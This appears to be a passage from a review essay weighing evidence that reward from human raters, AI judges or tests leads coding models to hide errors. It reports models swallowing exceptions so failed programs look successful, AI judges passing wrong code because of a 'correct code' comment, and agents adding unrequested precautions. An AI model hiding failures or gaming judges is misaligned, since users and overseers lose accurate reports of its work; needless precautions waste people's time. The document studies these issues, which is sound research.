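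Most of the time, ChatGPT, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, left at least one exception unhandled that could stop the program. This conflicts with a simple form of the Reward-Shaped Failure Hypothesis. If approval-based training by its nature pushed models to prevent crashes above all else, ChatGPT should have wrapped its code for these tasks in exception handlers, especially as all of the tasks could raise exceptions.

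The two can be reconciled in several ways. Raters may seldom have run ChatGPT's code, or may have run it only on inputs that worked, so they would have had no reason to reward it for avoiding crashes. The label is also coarse, because a program gets it for a single unhandled exception and could swallow a second one while still appearing only among the 81. The pressure to avoid crashes might also come mainly from later and heavier reinforcement learning, perhaps on tests. This last explanation could well be right, but accepting it means giving up the claim that RLHF inherently produces the habit.

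Ren and colleagues then tried three kinds of prompt. The first was a general reminder, "Please pay attention to potential exceptions." The second named the exception to watch for. The third also gave the condition that triggers it and asked the model to check for that condition. The number of tasks with each label changed a great deal:

| Label | No reminder | General reminder | Exception named | Exception and condition given |
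|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete handling | 81 | 35 | 4 | 3 |
| Incorrect handling | 4 | 23 | 0 | 0 |
| Abuse of try-catch | 5 | 20 | 41 | 0 |
| Good practice | 2 | 14 | 47 | 89 |

The general reminder cut incomplete handling by more than half, but incorrect handling rose from 4 tasks to 23 and abuse of try-catch from 5 to 20. In the list task, the reminder led ChatGPT to catch a more general exception than the Java documentation recommends. So a vague request for robust code may produce more handlers, and less precise ones, without any change in the model's training.

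Part of the rise in abuse may come from the labelling. Each task got one label, and incomplete handling took priority over the other two. A program that both missed one exception and misused try-catch for another counted only as incomplete. If a reminder led the model to handle the missed exception, the program would then count as abuse, even if the misuse had been there all along.

In this study, code can count as abusing try-catch without failing silently. In the illustrated case, the code reports bad input, but the reviewers objected that it uses a try-catch block where an explicit check of the position would be clearer. None of the four labels measures how often a program hid an error from its user.

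The reviewers were experienced Java programmers who marked code down for leaving out exception handling far more often than for overusing it. If people with similar standards rated code for RLHF, they could reward a model for adding handlers just because doing so looks careful. But they would also penalise handlers they thought excessive, so the net effect would depend on which fault they saw more often.

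Programmers also use prompts to push models in the opposite direction, towards code that reports its errors. Some give their coding agents standing instructions to pass errors on to the caller, to assume that required data exists, and never to return an invalid default. Others have the agent review its changes and replace placeholder values with descriptive errors, because a model that fails to follow every instruction while writing can often find the lapses afterwards. These are practitioners' tips rather than measurements, but together with the results for ChatGPT, they are a reason not to draw conclusions about a model's training from its behaviour under one prompt.

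### Keeping a program running after it crashes

Much newer models face a dilemma close to Twiss's in a benchmark from September 2026. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Runtime Error Healing in Real-World Repositories*, collected 265 crashes from 18 real software projects. When a program hits one of these errors, their system pauses it and gives a coding agent the error message, the source code and the current values of the variables. The agent can either write code that changes those values, so that the program carries on from where it stopped, or decline and let the original exception through.

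Such a repair doesn't have to hide the failure. Tan and colleagues describe a fault in vLLM, a program that serves language models to many users at once, in which one malformed image could bring down the whole server. With a good repair, the server would reject that request with an error response and keep serving everyone else. Like Shore's batch handler, it would keep running and report the failure.

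Other repairs hide a problem. The image library Pillow raises an exception when an image file ends too early. An agent can avoid the exception by switching on a global setting that allows incomplete images. The program then continues, but Pillow also skips some integrity checks on later images, so a damaged file could pass unnoticed.

Tan and colleagues tested four agents with three models each. The best combination, OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.6-Terra, got the program to run to completion for 101 of the 265 crashes (38.11%) and to pass the relevant test for 76 (28.68%). About 25 programs, or roughly a quarter of those that finished, therefore ran to completion without passing. In everyday use, with no test to check the result, some of these could be silent failures.

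The benchmark measures how well agents can get a stopped program running again. Agents that try to continue are therefore doing what the researchers requested, and a failed repair may reflect lack of skill rather than a preference for code that looks successful. The result doesn't estimate how often the model hides errors when it writes ordinary code.

The researchers also built a checker that tracks the values changed by a repair and raises a flag if they might affect an operation that developers have chosen to protect, such as deleting a file or validating an image. Across all 12 combinations, it flagged 95 of the 545 runs that passed their tests (17.4%). Some flags concern actions such as deleting a cache file, which may be unsafe but doesn't conceal an error. Others may be false alarms, because in a separate trial on 684 controlled cases, the checker caught all 342 unsafe ones but also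 flagged about 68% of the safe ones.

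## Studies of code in public repositories

Small tests of finished models can't show how often silent failures get into real software, so several groups of researchers have looked at GitHub, where programmers share and develop code. Coding agents contribute to many projects there through pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers can merge or reject. Parris compared files from agents' pull requests with files he attributed to people, and the agents' files failed his check for swallowed exceptions about 1.4 times as often. This is fairly direct evidence that AI-written code has more of this defect, but the comparison has weaknesses and provides little evidence about the cause.

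### The 15 checks in AIRA

AIRA scans Python, JavaScript and TypeScript code without running it, a method called static analysis. Parris derived its 15 checks from his hypothesis, so each looks for a failure he expects reward to encourage. AIRA runs 13 of the checks automatically and leaves two to a human reviewer. It also rates the severity of each finding, and the table shows its ratings from his audit of six software systems.

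| Check | What it looks for | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Success integrity | Reporting success after a critical operation failed | High |
| Audit integrity | Losing audit records silently | High |
| Broad exception suppression | Swallowing or neutralising exceptions | Varies |
| Distributed fallback | Fallbacks scattered through the code | Low |
| Bypass paths | Flags or overrides that disable safeguards | High |
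| Ambiguous returns | `None` that could mean "nothing there" or "failed" | Medium |
| Parallel logic drift | Separate routes through the code that behave inconsistently | Human review |
| Unsupervised background tasks | Background work that nothing monitors | Medium |
| Environment-dependent safety | Safety rules relaxed outside the live system | High |
| Startup integrity | Catching a failure during startup and continuing | High |
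| Deterministic reasoning drift | Decisions that depend on settings with random results | High |
| Source-to-output lineage | Outputs that nobody can trace to their source | Human review |
| Confidence misrepresentation | Degraded results presented without a warning | Medium |
| Test coverage asymmetry | Fewer tests of failures than of normal operation | Varies |
| Retry drift | Repeating a write with no protection against doing it twice | High |

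The first version of `get_price` belongs under broad exception suppression. But Parris's main measure is the number of high-severity findings per file, which differs from the number of silent failures. It includes overrides that disable a safeguard, which may be visible, and leaves out scattered fallbacks, which AIRA always rated low severity. The check for ambiguous returns also doesn't fit the hypothesis well, because Parris expects models to return an optimistic value where `None` would be accurate. A model with that habit might return `None` less often and so do better on this check.

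In the six-system audit, AIRA scanned 1,643 files from business systems under development with AI assistance and produced 4,120 findings, of which 1,522 were high-severity. Exception suppression was the most common type, with 1,239. One system accounted for 3,487 of the findings, or 85%. The audit can't test Parris's hypothesis because it has no human-written code for comparison and covers the environment in which he formed the hypothesis. He presents the audit as a description of that environment, not as his main evidence.

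Of the 13 automated checks, 11 produced findings at a single severity level. AIRA's own rules assign the severity, so this pattern describes the scanner rather than the code and doesn't support his conclusion that different failures have consistent consequences.

### A mixed pilot

Parris next compared 300 files from agents' merged pull requests with 300 human-written files, 100 per language on each side. The agents' files came from a public collection that Li, Zhang and Hassan (2026), in *AIDev*, describe as 932,791 pull requests by five agents (OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code) up to 1 August 2025. The human files came from repositories with no commits since the start of 2022, when little AI-written code was in circulation. (A commit is a saved set of changes.)

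AIRA reported 80 high-severity findings in the AI files and 61 in the human ones. Parris gives the ratio as 1.32, though 80/61 is closer to 1.31. The human files had more medium-severity findings, 195 against 148, and more findings in total.

The high-severity excess came entirely from JavaScript:

| Language | AI files | Human files |
|---|---|---|
| JavaScript | 54 | 17 |
| Python | 11 | 12 |
| TypeScript | 15 | 32 |

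AI and human files were at parity in Python, and the human files looked worse in TypeScript. But one human file supplied 22 of the 32 findings in the human TypeScript files. Without it, the human rate falls from 0.32 per file to 0.10, below the AI rate of 0.15. Because the human TypeScript files came from only six repositories, Parris then drew six of the 55 AI repositories at random 5,000 times. The AI average matched or exceeded the human average without that file in 51% of the draws. He concludes that the reversal isn't robust, which is right, but the 51% isn't evidence that the AI files are worse either.

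The main measure is also sensitive to outliers like this one, because Parris counts every finding in a file separately and one file with many handlers can outweigh dozens of clean ones. Removing this file from the overall comparison too lowers the human rate from 0.203 to 0.130 and raises the ratio from 1.3 to about 2.0. One file in 600 therefore changes the human rate by more than the original gap between the two rates. Parris reports no similar check on the JavaScript files, which produced the whole excess.

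### The matched comparison

Parris replaced the human files because they had caused most of the problems. He collected 1,636 candidate files from GitHub pull requests with no sign of AI involvement and matched them to AI files by language and size, taking at most four from any one repository. This left 955 human files and 955 AI files.

| | AI files | Human files | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-severity findings | 415 | 231 | 1.80 |
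| High-severity findings per file | 0.435 | 0.242 | 1.80 |
| JavaScript, per file | 0.682 | 0.367 | 1.86 |
| Python, per file | 0.293 | 0.129 | 2.27 |
| TypeScript, per file | 0.319 | 0.224 | 1.42 |
| Failures on exception handling | 263 | 185 | 1.42 |

The difference now ran in the same direction in all three languages. The ratio for exception handling was also 1.42 in the pilot (61 failures against 43), which makes it the most consistent result in the paper. The human files did worse on unsupervised background tasks both times, with 96 failures against 80 in the matched comparison. The two groups were nearly equal on fallbacks, ambiguous returns and misrepresented confidence. Parris argues that this uneven pattern shows the scanner isn't just inflating every count for AI code. That seems fair, and a higher rate of suppressed exceptions is what the hypothesis most clearly predicts.

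The result on fallbacks supports him less. Returning a substitute value is central to the complaint about AI code, but the human files had 35 failures on this check and the AI files had 33. The published breakdown also covers only six of the 13 automated checks and omits success integrity, which checks for code that reports success after a failure. Readers therefore can't tell how much of the 1.80 comes from hidden errors and how much from other problems, such as unsafe retries.

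Parris reports no confidence intervals for these ratios. We can roughly estimate one for exception handling if we assume that each failure is one file, which seems to be how he counts them. Then 27.5% of AI files and 19.4% of human files failed, and the 95% interval for the ratio is about 1.2 to 1.7, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. However, this calculation treats files as independent, and files from one repository tend to resemble each other, so the true interval is wider. The 955 AI files came from only 135 repositories, while the human files came from 279. That is about seven AI files per repository, so the limit of four per repository can't have applied to them. A few AI repositories full of broad handlers could unduly affect the ratio.

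The high-severity rate also differed between the two samples of AI files, at 0.267 in the pilot and 0.435 in the matched comparison. That difference of 0.168 is nearly as large as the final gap between AI and human files (0.193). Parris credits the better human controls with removing the ambiguity over TypeScript, but those controls can't explain the change in Python, where the AI rate rose from 0.11 to 0.29 while the human rate barely moved, from 0.12 to 0.13. Both AI samples came from the same collection of pull requests, so either the choice of files matters a lot or something about the scanning changed.

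### Does the scanner treat both sides alike?

AIRA applies the same rules to AI and human code, so deriving them from the hypothesis doesn't automatically favor it. But Parris designed the rules after watching AI tools at work, so they may detect the ways AI code hides errors better than the ways people do. For example, a person might hide the same failure by ignoring a status code that a function returns, which leaves no exception handler for the scanner to find.

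Parris does not report checking a sample of files by hand, which would be needed to see how many real cases AIRA misses on each side and how many of its findings are false alarms. He also designed the tool, ran it and interpreted the results alone, and he rebuilt the human side after seeing mixed results in the pilot. He had good reasons for the change and discloses it, but an analysis plan fixed in advance would have been more convincing. The scanner is open source, so other researchers could repeat the work.

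Errors in the labels probably make the measured difference between AI and human files too small. The new human files may include AI-written code whose authors didn't disclose it, which would make the two groups look more alike. If 20% of the human files were really AI-written and had the AI rate of 0.435, the rate in the remaining files would be about 0.194, and the true ratio of the AI rate to the human rate would be 2.2 instead of 1.8. An agent may also have edited a file that people wrote years earlier, so some findings attributed to AI may be in code that people wrote.

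### Agents and people get different work

Parris acknowledges that he did not match files by what they do. A program that calls five web services has many more operations that can fail than a library of mathematical functions. If developers give agents more programs like the first, agents' files will contain more exception handlers, and probably more bad ones, even if agents and people handle each risky call the same way.

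*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) gives good reason to expect such differences. It compared 24,014 merged pull requests from agents with 5,081 from people, all from the AIDev collection, and found a large difference in the number of commits and medium-sized differences in the number of files touched and lines deleted. Matching files by size doesn't remove these differences. Parris took his controls from elsewhere because AIDev lacked the text of the human changes, but Ogenrwot and Businge retrieved that text from GitHub, so controls from the same collection were possible.

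Another way to deal with the problem is to give people and models the same task. For *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) took human-written functions from open-source projects and had models write new versions from each function's docstring, the short description that accompanies it. This produced 787,562 pairs in Python, Java and C. They argue that any difference within a pair comes from who wrote the code, not from the choice of task or the repository's customs.

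The models' functions had roughly half the lines and half the branching of the human ones. Exception handlers normally count as branches, so this fits poorly with the idea that models put handlers everywhere. But the pairs aren't perfectly comparable, because the human function has often grown over years of maintenance, perhaps gaining a handler after each fault users reported, while the model is given only one description. Shorter functions could also contain a higher proportion of silent handlers.

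Results also depend on which defect researchers count. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared five agents with people and found negligible differences in the number of suspicious security patterns per line. This doesn't contradict the result on exception handling, which concerns a different defect, but it means AI code in public repositories isn't worse on every measure.

### An AI reviewer that found almost nothing

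Parris also gave parts of the largest audited system to a language model, MiniMax M2, and asked it to apply AIRA's checks. By his count, the scanner reported 44 problems for every one the model reported. He takes this as a sign that models' tendency to suppress failures affects how they review code as well as how they write it.

| Material | Scanner findings | Model findings |
|---|---|---|
| Whole repository (1,124 files) | 3,297 | 0 |
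| `engine/runtime` directory (28 files) | 222 | 5 |
| `api` directory (58 files) | 250 | 6 |
| Single file `critic_infrastructure.py` | 34 | 6 |
| Single file `deliberation.py` | 26 | 0 |
| Single file `startup.py` | 29 | 0 |

Parris doesn't explain how he arrived at 44 to 1, but it matches a single row, the 222 findings against 5 in the `engine/runtime` directory. The model reported zero findings for the whole repository, but part of that prompt was cut off because it was too long, so the zero is little evidence of the model's judgment. He considers the results for the three single files the most reliable because none of their text was cut. Together they give 89 findings against 6, about 15 to 1.

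Even that overstates the disagreement if the scanner counts every occurrence of a fault and the model reports each kind of fault once. Comparing their verdicts on each check is fairer. The scanner failed the three files on 22 checks in all, and the model passed them on 17 of those, including all 15 in `deliberation.py` and `startup.py`. Parris calls the model's passes "suppression", which assumes that the scanner was right, but he gives no independent judgment of which was. Some of the faults the scanner flagged could be false alarms that the model correctly ignored.

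If the model did miss these defects, the result would matter for training that uses AI models as raters, because a rater that overlooks swallowed exceptions can't penalise them. But it would not show that reward caused the oversight. A model could also miss them because the prompt was unclear, the task was too hard, or it had learned from people who considered such code acceptable.

### 41,374 broad handlers and no human baseline

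*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026), a much larger study, counted exception handlers but did not compare AI code to human code. Liu, Widyasari and colleagues collected 302,579 commits by GitHub Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini and Devin from 6,299 GitHub projects, each with at least 100 stars (user bookmarks, a rough sign of popularity). They identified these commits by explicit marks in the commit records, such as an agent's name or email address.

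To handle mixed files, the researchers ran standard static-analysis tools on the code just before and just after each commit. They counted a problem against the AI only if it was new and on a line the commit had changed. Two of the researchers then checked samples by hand. They confirmed the AI's involvement in all 99 commits they could verify and judged 85.9% of 99 reported problems to be real.

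The tools found 484,366 new problems in 27,677 commits. In the remaining commits, about 91% of the total, they detected none. Most of the problems were code smells, which are patterns that make code harder to maintain but don't necessarily break it. Broad exception handling was the most common problem, with 41,374 cases, or 14.9% of the problems in Python.

One case comes from ArchiveBox, an open-source project with more than 27,000 stars. Claude Code added these lines to load data from a file:

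```python
try:
    with open(json_path) as f:
        data = json.load(f)
except:
    pass
```

An `except` with no exception type catches every exception, and `pass` ignores it. If the file is missing or damaged, the program carries on without the data or a log entry. The project fixed this within hours, in a commit that addressed review comments from `cubic-dev-ai`, apparently an automated reviewer. So at least one AI reviewer seems to have caught the kind of defect that Parris's evaluator passed.

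Another common problem in the same study was the use of undefined names, which Liu and colleagues found 23,856 times. In one case, Devin wrote a function that passed on a value called `cache` without defining it. Python usually raises an exception when it reaches such a line, but a broad handler around the line would hide the mistake, as with the misspelt `databse`. The study doesn't report how often undefined names appear inside broad handlers.

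The count of 41,374 broad handlers doesn't show that AI models hide errors unusually often, because there is no human figure to compare it with. Liu and colleagues chose not to build a human baseline because developers often use AI without leaving a trace, which could make the baseline unreliable and bias the results. They also report that AI commits removed slightly more code smells than they added, 439,817 against 432,748. They don't give separate figures for broad handlers, so agents may have removed more of them than they wrote, or far fewer.

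The count also includes broad handlers that log the error, not just silent ones like the one in ArchiveBox.

### Do agents log errors, and do tests reach them?

Ouatiti, Sayagh and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?*, compared agents' and people's logging within the same projects, which removes much of the variation in logging conventions between projects. Agents changed log statements less often than people did in 45 of 77 projects. But in 58.4% of projects, agents and people put nearly the same share of their log statements in `try` and `except` blocks or their equivalents in other languages.

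That is mild evidence against the idea that agents are unusually silent about errors. It isn't conclusive, because the measure is the share of log statements that are in error handlers, not the share of handlers that log something. An agent could write three times as many handlers as a person and leave most of them empty without changing the measured share.

Error handling also tends to go untested. Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026), in *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, ran the test suites of 44 projects on merged changes from agents and recorded which new lines the tests executed. The tests did not execute 81.0% of the new lines classed as try-catch in Python and 86.0% in Java.

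In Java this stands out, since tests missed only 16.1% of new assignments, but the figure is based on just 43 lines. The Python figure is based on 1,356 lines but stands out much less, because tests missed most new Python code of nearly every kind, including 63.1% of assignments and 73.6% of method calls. Dipongkor and colleagues have no human comparison either. People may also neglect to test their error handling, which is awkward to test because someone has to cause the error first.

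The classification also makes the result harder to apply to fallback values. Dipongkor and colleagues labelled each line by the innermost construct containing it, so the `return 0` inside the handler of `get_price` would count as a return statement. Tests missed 71.4% of new return statements in Python, but that category also includes returns that aren't fallbacks.

These results bear on the test-based version of the hypothesis. If the tests used in training resemble those in public projects, they rarely run the handlers, so they do little to directly encourage or discourage silent failure. But developers may write much better tests for training than these projects have.

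### Why repositories can't identify the cause

A flawless study that confirmed Parris's ratio of 1.42 for exception handling would establish that the agents, on the work people gave them, suppressed exceptions more often than people did. But because all of those agents had completed their training and the repositories contain no matching code from the base models, the cause could lie in any stage of training or in the instructions people gave.

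The excess over human code doesn't rule out imitation either. A model that copied the average of its training data could still differ from these controls, because that data also includes tutorials, abandoned scripts and other code unlike a merged pull request. Agents can also copy code from the project they're working on. If one file catches every exception, an agent may do the same in the next file to match the project's style.

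Checks on pull requests before they are merged could also create part of the pattern. Suppose an agent's drafts contain ten bugs that cause crashes and ten that fail silently. If tests and reviewers catch eight of the crashing bugs but only three of the silent ones, the merged code contains two crashing bugs and seven silent ones. The silent share has risen from 50% to 78% without any change in the model. Human code goes through checks too, but their effect on the comparison would cancel out only if they were equally strict for both. In this example, people's approval favors code that hides its errors, as the hypothesis says, but it does so after training.

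Comparing agents doesn't isolate the effect of training for apparent helpfulness. Liu and colleagues found that the share of commits with at least one new problem ranged from 7.5% for GitHub Copilot to 14.8% for Gemini, but they caution that such differences may reflect how people use the tools. The tools also run on different models, whose training differs in many undisclosed ways. Testing Parris's prediction about the share of silent failures would also require counting loud failures on the same tasks.

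## What human and AI raters reward in code

Public repositories show what finished models write, but the approval-based versions of Parris's hypothesis are true only if raters score a program that hides a failure above one that reports it. In the pricing example, this depended on the score raters give an honest error and on *d*, the chance that they notice a hidden one.

None of the studies below asked raters to compare a silent fallback with an error message that reports the failure, so their evidence is indirect. A direct experiment would not be hard to design. Researchers could disconnect the database, show raters the error message from one version of `get_price` and the false $33.33 average from the other, and ask which program they prefer. They could then vary whether raters can read the code, whether they know the right answer, and how much time they have.

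### Precautions against failures that can't happen

The closest evidence about human raters comes from *ParanoiaEval* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of excessive caution. It contains 200 pairs of programming tasks built from 50 open-source projects. The tasks in each pair differ in a single fact, which makes some precaution unnecessary.

In one pair, the agent has to replace old code for counting the 1s in a binary number with a newer Python method, `int.bit_count()`. In the first version, the project supports only Python 3.10 and later, where the method always exists, so a fallback for older versions is unnecessary. In the second, a note in the file says that another tool copies this code and still runs on Python 3.8, so a fallback might be useful. The agent always gets the deciding fact rather than an instruction such as "do not add checks", and has to work out what that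 fact implies.

Luo and colleagues ran eight models on all 400 tasks three times, for 9,600 runs. Four were Claude models using Anthropic's Claude Code agent, and four were GPT models using OpenAI's Codex. An AI judge decided whether each run contained a precaution that the fact would rule out. The judge agreed with human experts on 96.5% of the 200 runs they had labelled.

When the fact was present, the share of runs with an unneeded precaution ranged from 11.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 58.7% for Claude Opus 5. The effect of the fact depended heavily on its type:

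| Why the precaution is unneeded | Runs with the precaution, fact absent | Runs with the precaution, fact present |
|---|---|---|
| The failure cannot occur | 39.2% | 30.2% |
| Someone or something else already handles the risk | 21.8% | 20.9% |
| The user has said how much checking is enough | 78.5% | 26.4% |
| The user has already accepted the risk | 54.0% | 19.3% |

Guards and fallbacks against impossible failures are the closest to what Karpathy complained about, and information showing that the failure was impossible barely reduced them. One reason may be that this information was mostly in the project's files, where an agent could more easily overlook it, whereas facts about the user's wishes were in the instructions. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two explanations.

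The benchmark also has no human baseline. Programmers given the same tasks might add unneeded fallbacks too, so 30.2% doesn't show that agents are more cautious than people.

More importantly, an unneeded precaution does not necessarily make code fail silently. Luo and colleagues list broad exception handling or silent defaults as the typical unneeded precaution in only seven of the 50 task pairs about impossible failures, and they give no separate result for those seven. In the others, the typical precaution is something like a lock, a backup or a redundant type check.

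One pair even asks the agent to repair a swallowed exception. The configuration library Dynaconf treated every import error as a missing module, which hid errors in the user's own settings file, and the agent has to narrow the handler so that it no longer hides them. In this pair, the unneeded precaution is running a full test suite that the project's automated system already runs. An agent could therefore score perfectly on this benchmark and still write code that fails silently elsewhere.

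### Developers disliked the extra caution

Luo and colleagues also recruited 20 developers who each had at least five years of professional experience and regularly used coding agents. The developers rated 800 runs, with two ratings per run. Half of the runs contained an unneeded precaution. All 800 runs had passed their tests and came from the versions of the tasks in which the deciding fact was present. The developers didn't know which model had produced a run or what the AI judge had decided.

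They rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would accept the output as it was:

| Runs | Average satisfaction | Would accept as is |
|---|---|---|
| No unneeded precaution | 3.85 | 78% |
| Any unneeded precaution | 2.58 | 38% |
| Minor, such as one or two extra lines | 3.05 | 52% |
| Larger, such as a fallback or a new file | 2.20 | 27% |

Runs with extra precautions scored lower, which is evidence against the idea that raters simply like defensive code because it looks careful. Satisfaction was 1.10 points lower (2.72 against 3.82) even where the precaution guarded against an impossible failure, the category with the most guards and fallbacks. A reward model fitted to these ratings would probably learn to penalise superfluous handlers.

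But the conditions were unusually favourable to that result. The record of each run included the deciding fact, and the instructions told developers that the task had been completed correctly. Someone who didn't know that the project had dropped old versions of Python might consider the fallback thoughtful. The rating scale also described low scores by wasted time, hard-to-maintain code and corrections needed before use, which are problems that unneeded work causes, and it did not mention protection against faults.

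The comparison is not a controlled experiment either. The researchers chose runs with and without unneeded precautions from the same tasks when they could, but they did not test the same program with and without an added handler. Runs with extra precautions may have been slower or messier in other ways. Some of the precautions were extra test runs that left no trace in the code, so an RLHF rater who sees only the finished program would not penalise them.

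The study provides even less evidence about crash avoidance. Every run had passed its tests, so developers never had to choose between a program that stopped and one that continued with a false result. In the pricing example, the database really can fail, and a programmer has to decide what should happen then. Developers who dislike protection against impossible failures may still like a program that keeps running after a real one, at least until someone checks the answer.

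It is a little puzzling that recent models take these precautions so often when experienced developers dislike them so much. The people who rate code during training may know less about the project or look less carefully than these developers did. Or the habit may have little to do with human raters. Rewarding models for passing tests would do almost nothing to remove it, because 92.7% of the runs with an unneeded precaution still passed their tests, compared with about 94% of all runs in which the fact was present.

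### AI judges believe comments

Developers also use AI models as raters. Researchers can experiment on these more easily than on human raters, by changing one feature of a program and having the model rate it again. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang et al., 2025) did this with solutions to beginner-level programming contest problems. For each of five programming languages, it used 200 problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution written by people. The model was given the problem and one solution, without tests, and classified the solution as correct or incorrect.

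The researchers then made changes that left the program's behaviour exactly as it was. The simplest was to add the comment "correct code" at the top. This made all the judges more lenient. For incorrect solutions in Python, the share that four of them wrongly passed rose as follows:

| Judge | Without the comment | With the comment |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.9% | 49.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36.5% | 48.2% |
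| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.3% | 34.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.5% | 41.9% |

The comment also raised pass rates for correct solutions. For Gemini, the pass rate rose by 8.4 percentage points for correct solutions and 11.7 for incorrect ones, or about 10 on average. Suppose a developer trains a model with a reward of 1 when this judge passes a program and 0 otherwise. Adding the comment then adds about 0.10 to the average reward. By the formula given earlier for the best possible solution, with β = 0.1, a model that wrote such comments 10% of the time would end up writing them about 23% of the time, although they never improve a program.

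When Moon and colleagues instead added a more cautious comment, such as "I'm new to coding", judges usually became stricter. This may be relevant to silent failure, because if a judge takes any admission of weakness as a sign of bad code, it could also mark down a program that reports what it can't do. But an error message about a lost database connection is a very different kind of admission, and the researchers didn't test one.

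The judges' response to useless code is more relevant to exception handlers. Moon and colleagues inserted complete functions that the program never called. With eight of these functions in each Python program, Gemini passed 53.4% of incorrect solutions, up from 36.5%, and it also passed more of the correct ones. Exception handlers are similar in one respect: they don't change the result of a run without faults. A judge that rewards extra code could therefore reward handlers too.

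The similarity is limited, though. Eight unused functions made the programs about six times as long, whereas the handler in `get_price` adds three short lines. A single unused function had no consistent effect across judges, and it made GPT-4o stricter on Python solutions. The researchers concede they can't distinguish the effect of length from that of apparent complexity. A judge may also have a good reason to value a handler, but never has one to value a function that nothing calls.

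Having Gemini write test cases before giving its verdict helped only somewhat. Moon and colleagues found that the "correct code" comment still raised the share of incorrect Python solutions it passed from 30.3% to 37.0%. Writing the tests also reduced its accuracy on unaltered programs from 71.6% to about 66.8%.

These judges are old by now, and newer ones may resist such simple tricks, but a more recent experiment suggests that the general problem remains. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) asked judges to choose the better of two answers. They kept the code the same and changed only the judge's prompt, adding one of twelve cues, such as a remark about who had written an answer or a distracting piece of text. The distracting text reduced one GPT-based judge's accuracy at choosing between sets of tests from 77.46% to 62.51%.

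Several cues in the prompt pushed the judge towards a particular answer, which raised its accuracy when that answer was right and lowered it when the answer was wrong. A developer's rubric is also part of the prompt, so a rubric that praises robustness might lead a judge to favor broad exception handlers, and one that treats swallowed exceptions as a defect might lead it to reject them. Zhao and colleagues did not test either kind of rubric, but if rubrics do have this effect, RLAIF could train models to write broad handlers or to avoid them, depending on a few sentences that outsiders rarely see.

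### Reward models and longer code

*CodeScaler* (2026) describes a reward model for code and, unusually, analyzes the model's mistakes. The analysis covers groups of attempts at the same programming problem, where running the code had already shown which attempts were correct. The model gave the highest score to a wrong attempt in 347 groups and the lowest score to a correct attempt in 166.

Among the programs the model ranked first, the incorrect ones were 28% longer than the correct ones and contained 37% more keywords associated with algorithms. Among those it ranked last, the correct ones were only about half as long as the incorrect ones. *CodeScaler* concludes that the model relies partly on length and keywords to judge quality.

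That may be true, but the figures don't establish it. Models get hard problems wrong more often, and those problems also tend to need longer programs. So the top-scoring program for a hard problem would be longer and more likely to fail even if the reward model ignored length. To rule this out, someone would have to lengthen a program without changing what it does and see whether the score rises, as Moon and colleagues did with their judges.

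If reward models favor longer code, error handlers would benefit slightly, along with comments, helper functions and anything else that adds length. A preference for length can't explain why a model would write a silent handler in particular, because a handler that logs the error and raises it again is longer than a silent one.

Developers may not notice a preference for silent handlers, because common measures of code quality aren't designed to detect one. *Themis* (2026) compares code reward models on five criteria: correctness, speed, memory use, readability and maintainability, and security. A swallowed exception could count against a program under correctness or under readability and maintainability, but only if the test pairs include one. *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026) compares the preferences of experts and models on four aspects of code,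 which include comments, modularity and readability but not error handling. Parris's trial of an AI reviewer covered error handling, but without an independent check of the reviewer's verdicts.

### How much checking agents' code receives

People also judge an agent's code outside training, when they decide whether to merge its pull requests. Their decisions would matter for the hypothesis if model developers treated merged code as approved and trained models on it. These decisions also give some idea of how carefully people check code when they aren't rating it for a study.

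Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests by agents from the AIDev collection, all in projects with at least 100 stars:

| Recorded review | Share of agents' pull requests |
|---|---|
| None | 61.4% |
| By AI agents only | 22.7% |
| With some human participation | 15.9% |

Even the 15.9% overstates how often people evaluated the code in writing. Some human comments were instructions to an agent, such as to fix a formatting error, and the researchers counted remarks as short as "lgtm" (looks good to me) as human review. But a maintainer can read a change carefully and merge it without commenting, so the share of pull requests that a person inspected could be much higher.

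The same study gives little support for the idea that people trust agents too much. In projects with pull requests from both agents and humans, people visibly took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the humans'. The main difference was how often people were the only commenters, which was the case for 25.2% of reviewed pull requests written by humans and 8.1% of those written by agents.

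In the pricing example, these figures would give a *d* of 0.39 if every recorded review, by a person or an AI, caught a swallowed exception and nobody else did. Hiding the error would then score better on average under the original invented scores, where the threshold is 0.71, but worse if an honest error scores 0.6, which lowers the threshold to 0.29. So even a good estimate of how often reviewers look would not tell us whether hiding the error scores better unless we also knew how they score an honest error.

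### Why a merge is a weak sign of approval

*Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) reports that projects merged 28.3% of agents' pull requests almost immediately. These were smaller than the others and less likely to change important configuration files, so a quick decision may often have been reasonable. But a quick merge is little evidence of whether the maintainer read the error handling.

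A failure to merge is just as hard to interpret. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 353 rejected pull requests by hand and found signs of technical failure in 35.7%. Another 31.2% were closed for process reasons, such as duplication or inactivity, and the remaining 33.1% had too little evidence to determine why they were rejected.

Bug fixes show the same pattern. Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh (2026), in *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests*, read the discussions of 306 rejected fixes and could find no clear reason for 49.3% of the rejections. Inactivity accounted for 17.3%, and maintainers closed only 5.6% because the fix was incorrect or incomplete. Hiding an error is not among the 14 reasons they list, although a reviewer who noticed a hidden error might have called the fix incorrect. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull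 Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) covers 8,106 bug fixes and reports that another pull request had already solved the problem in 22.1% of the cases closed without merging.

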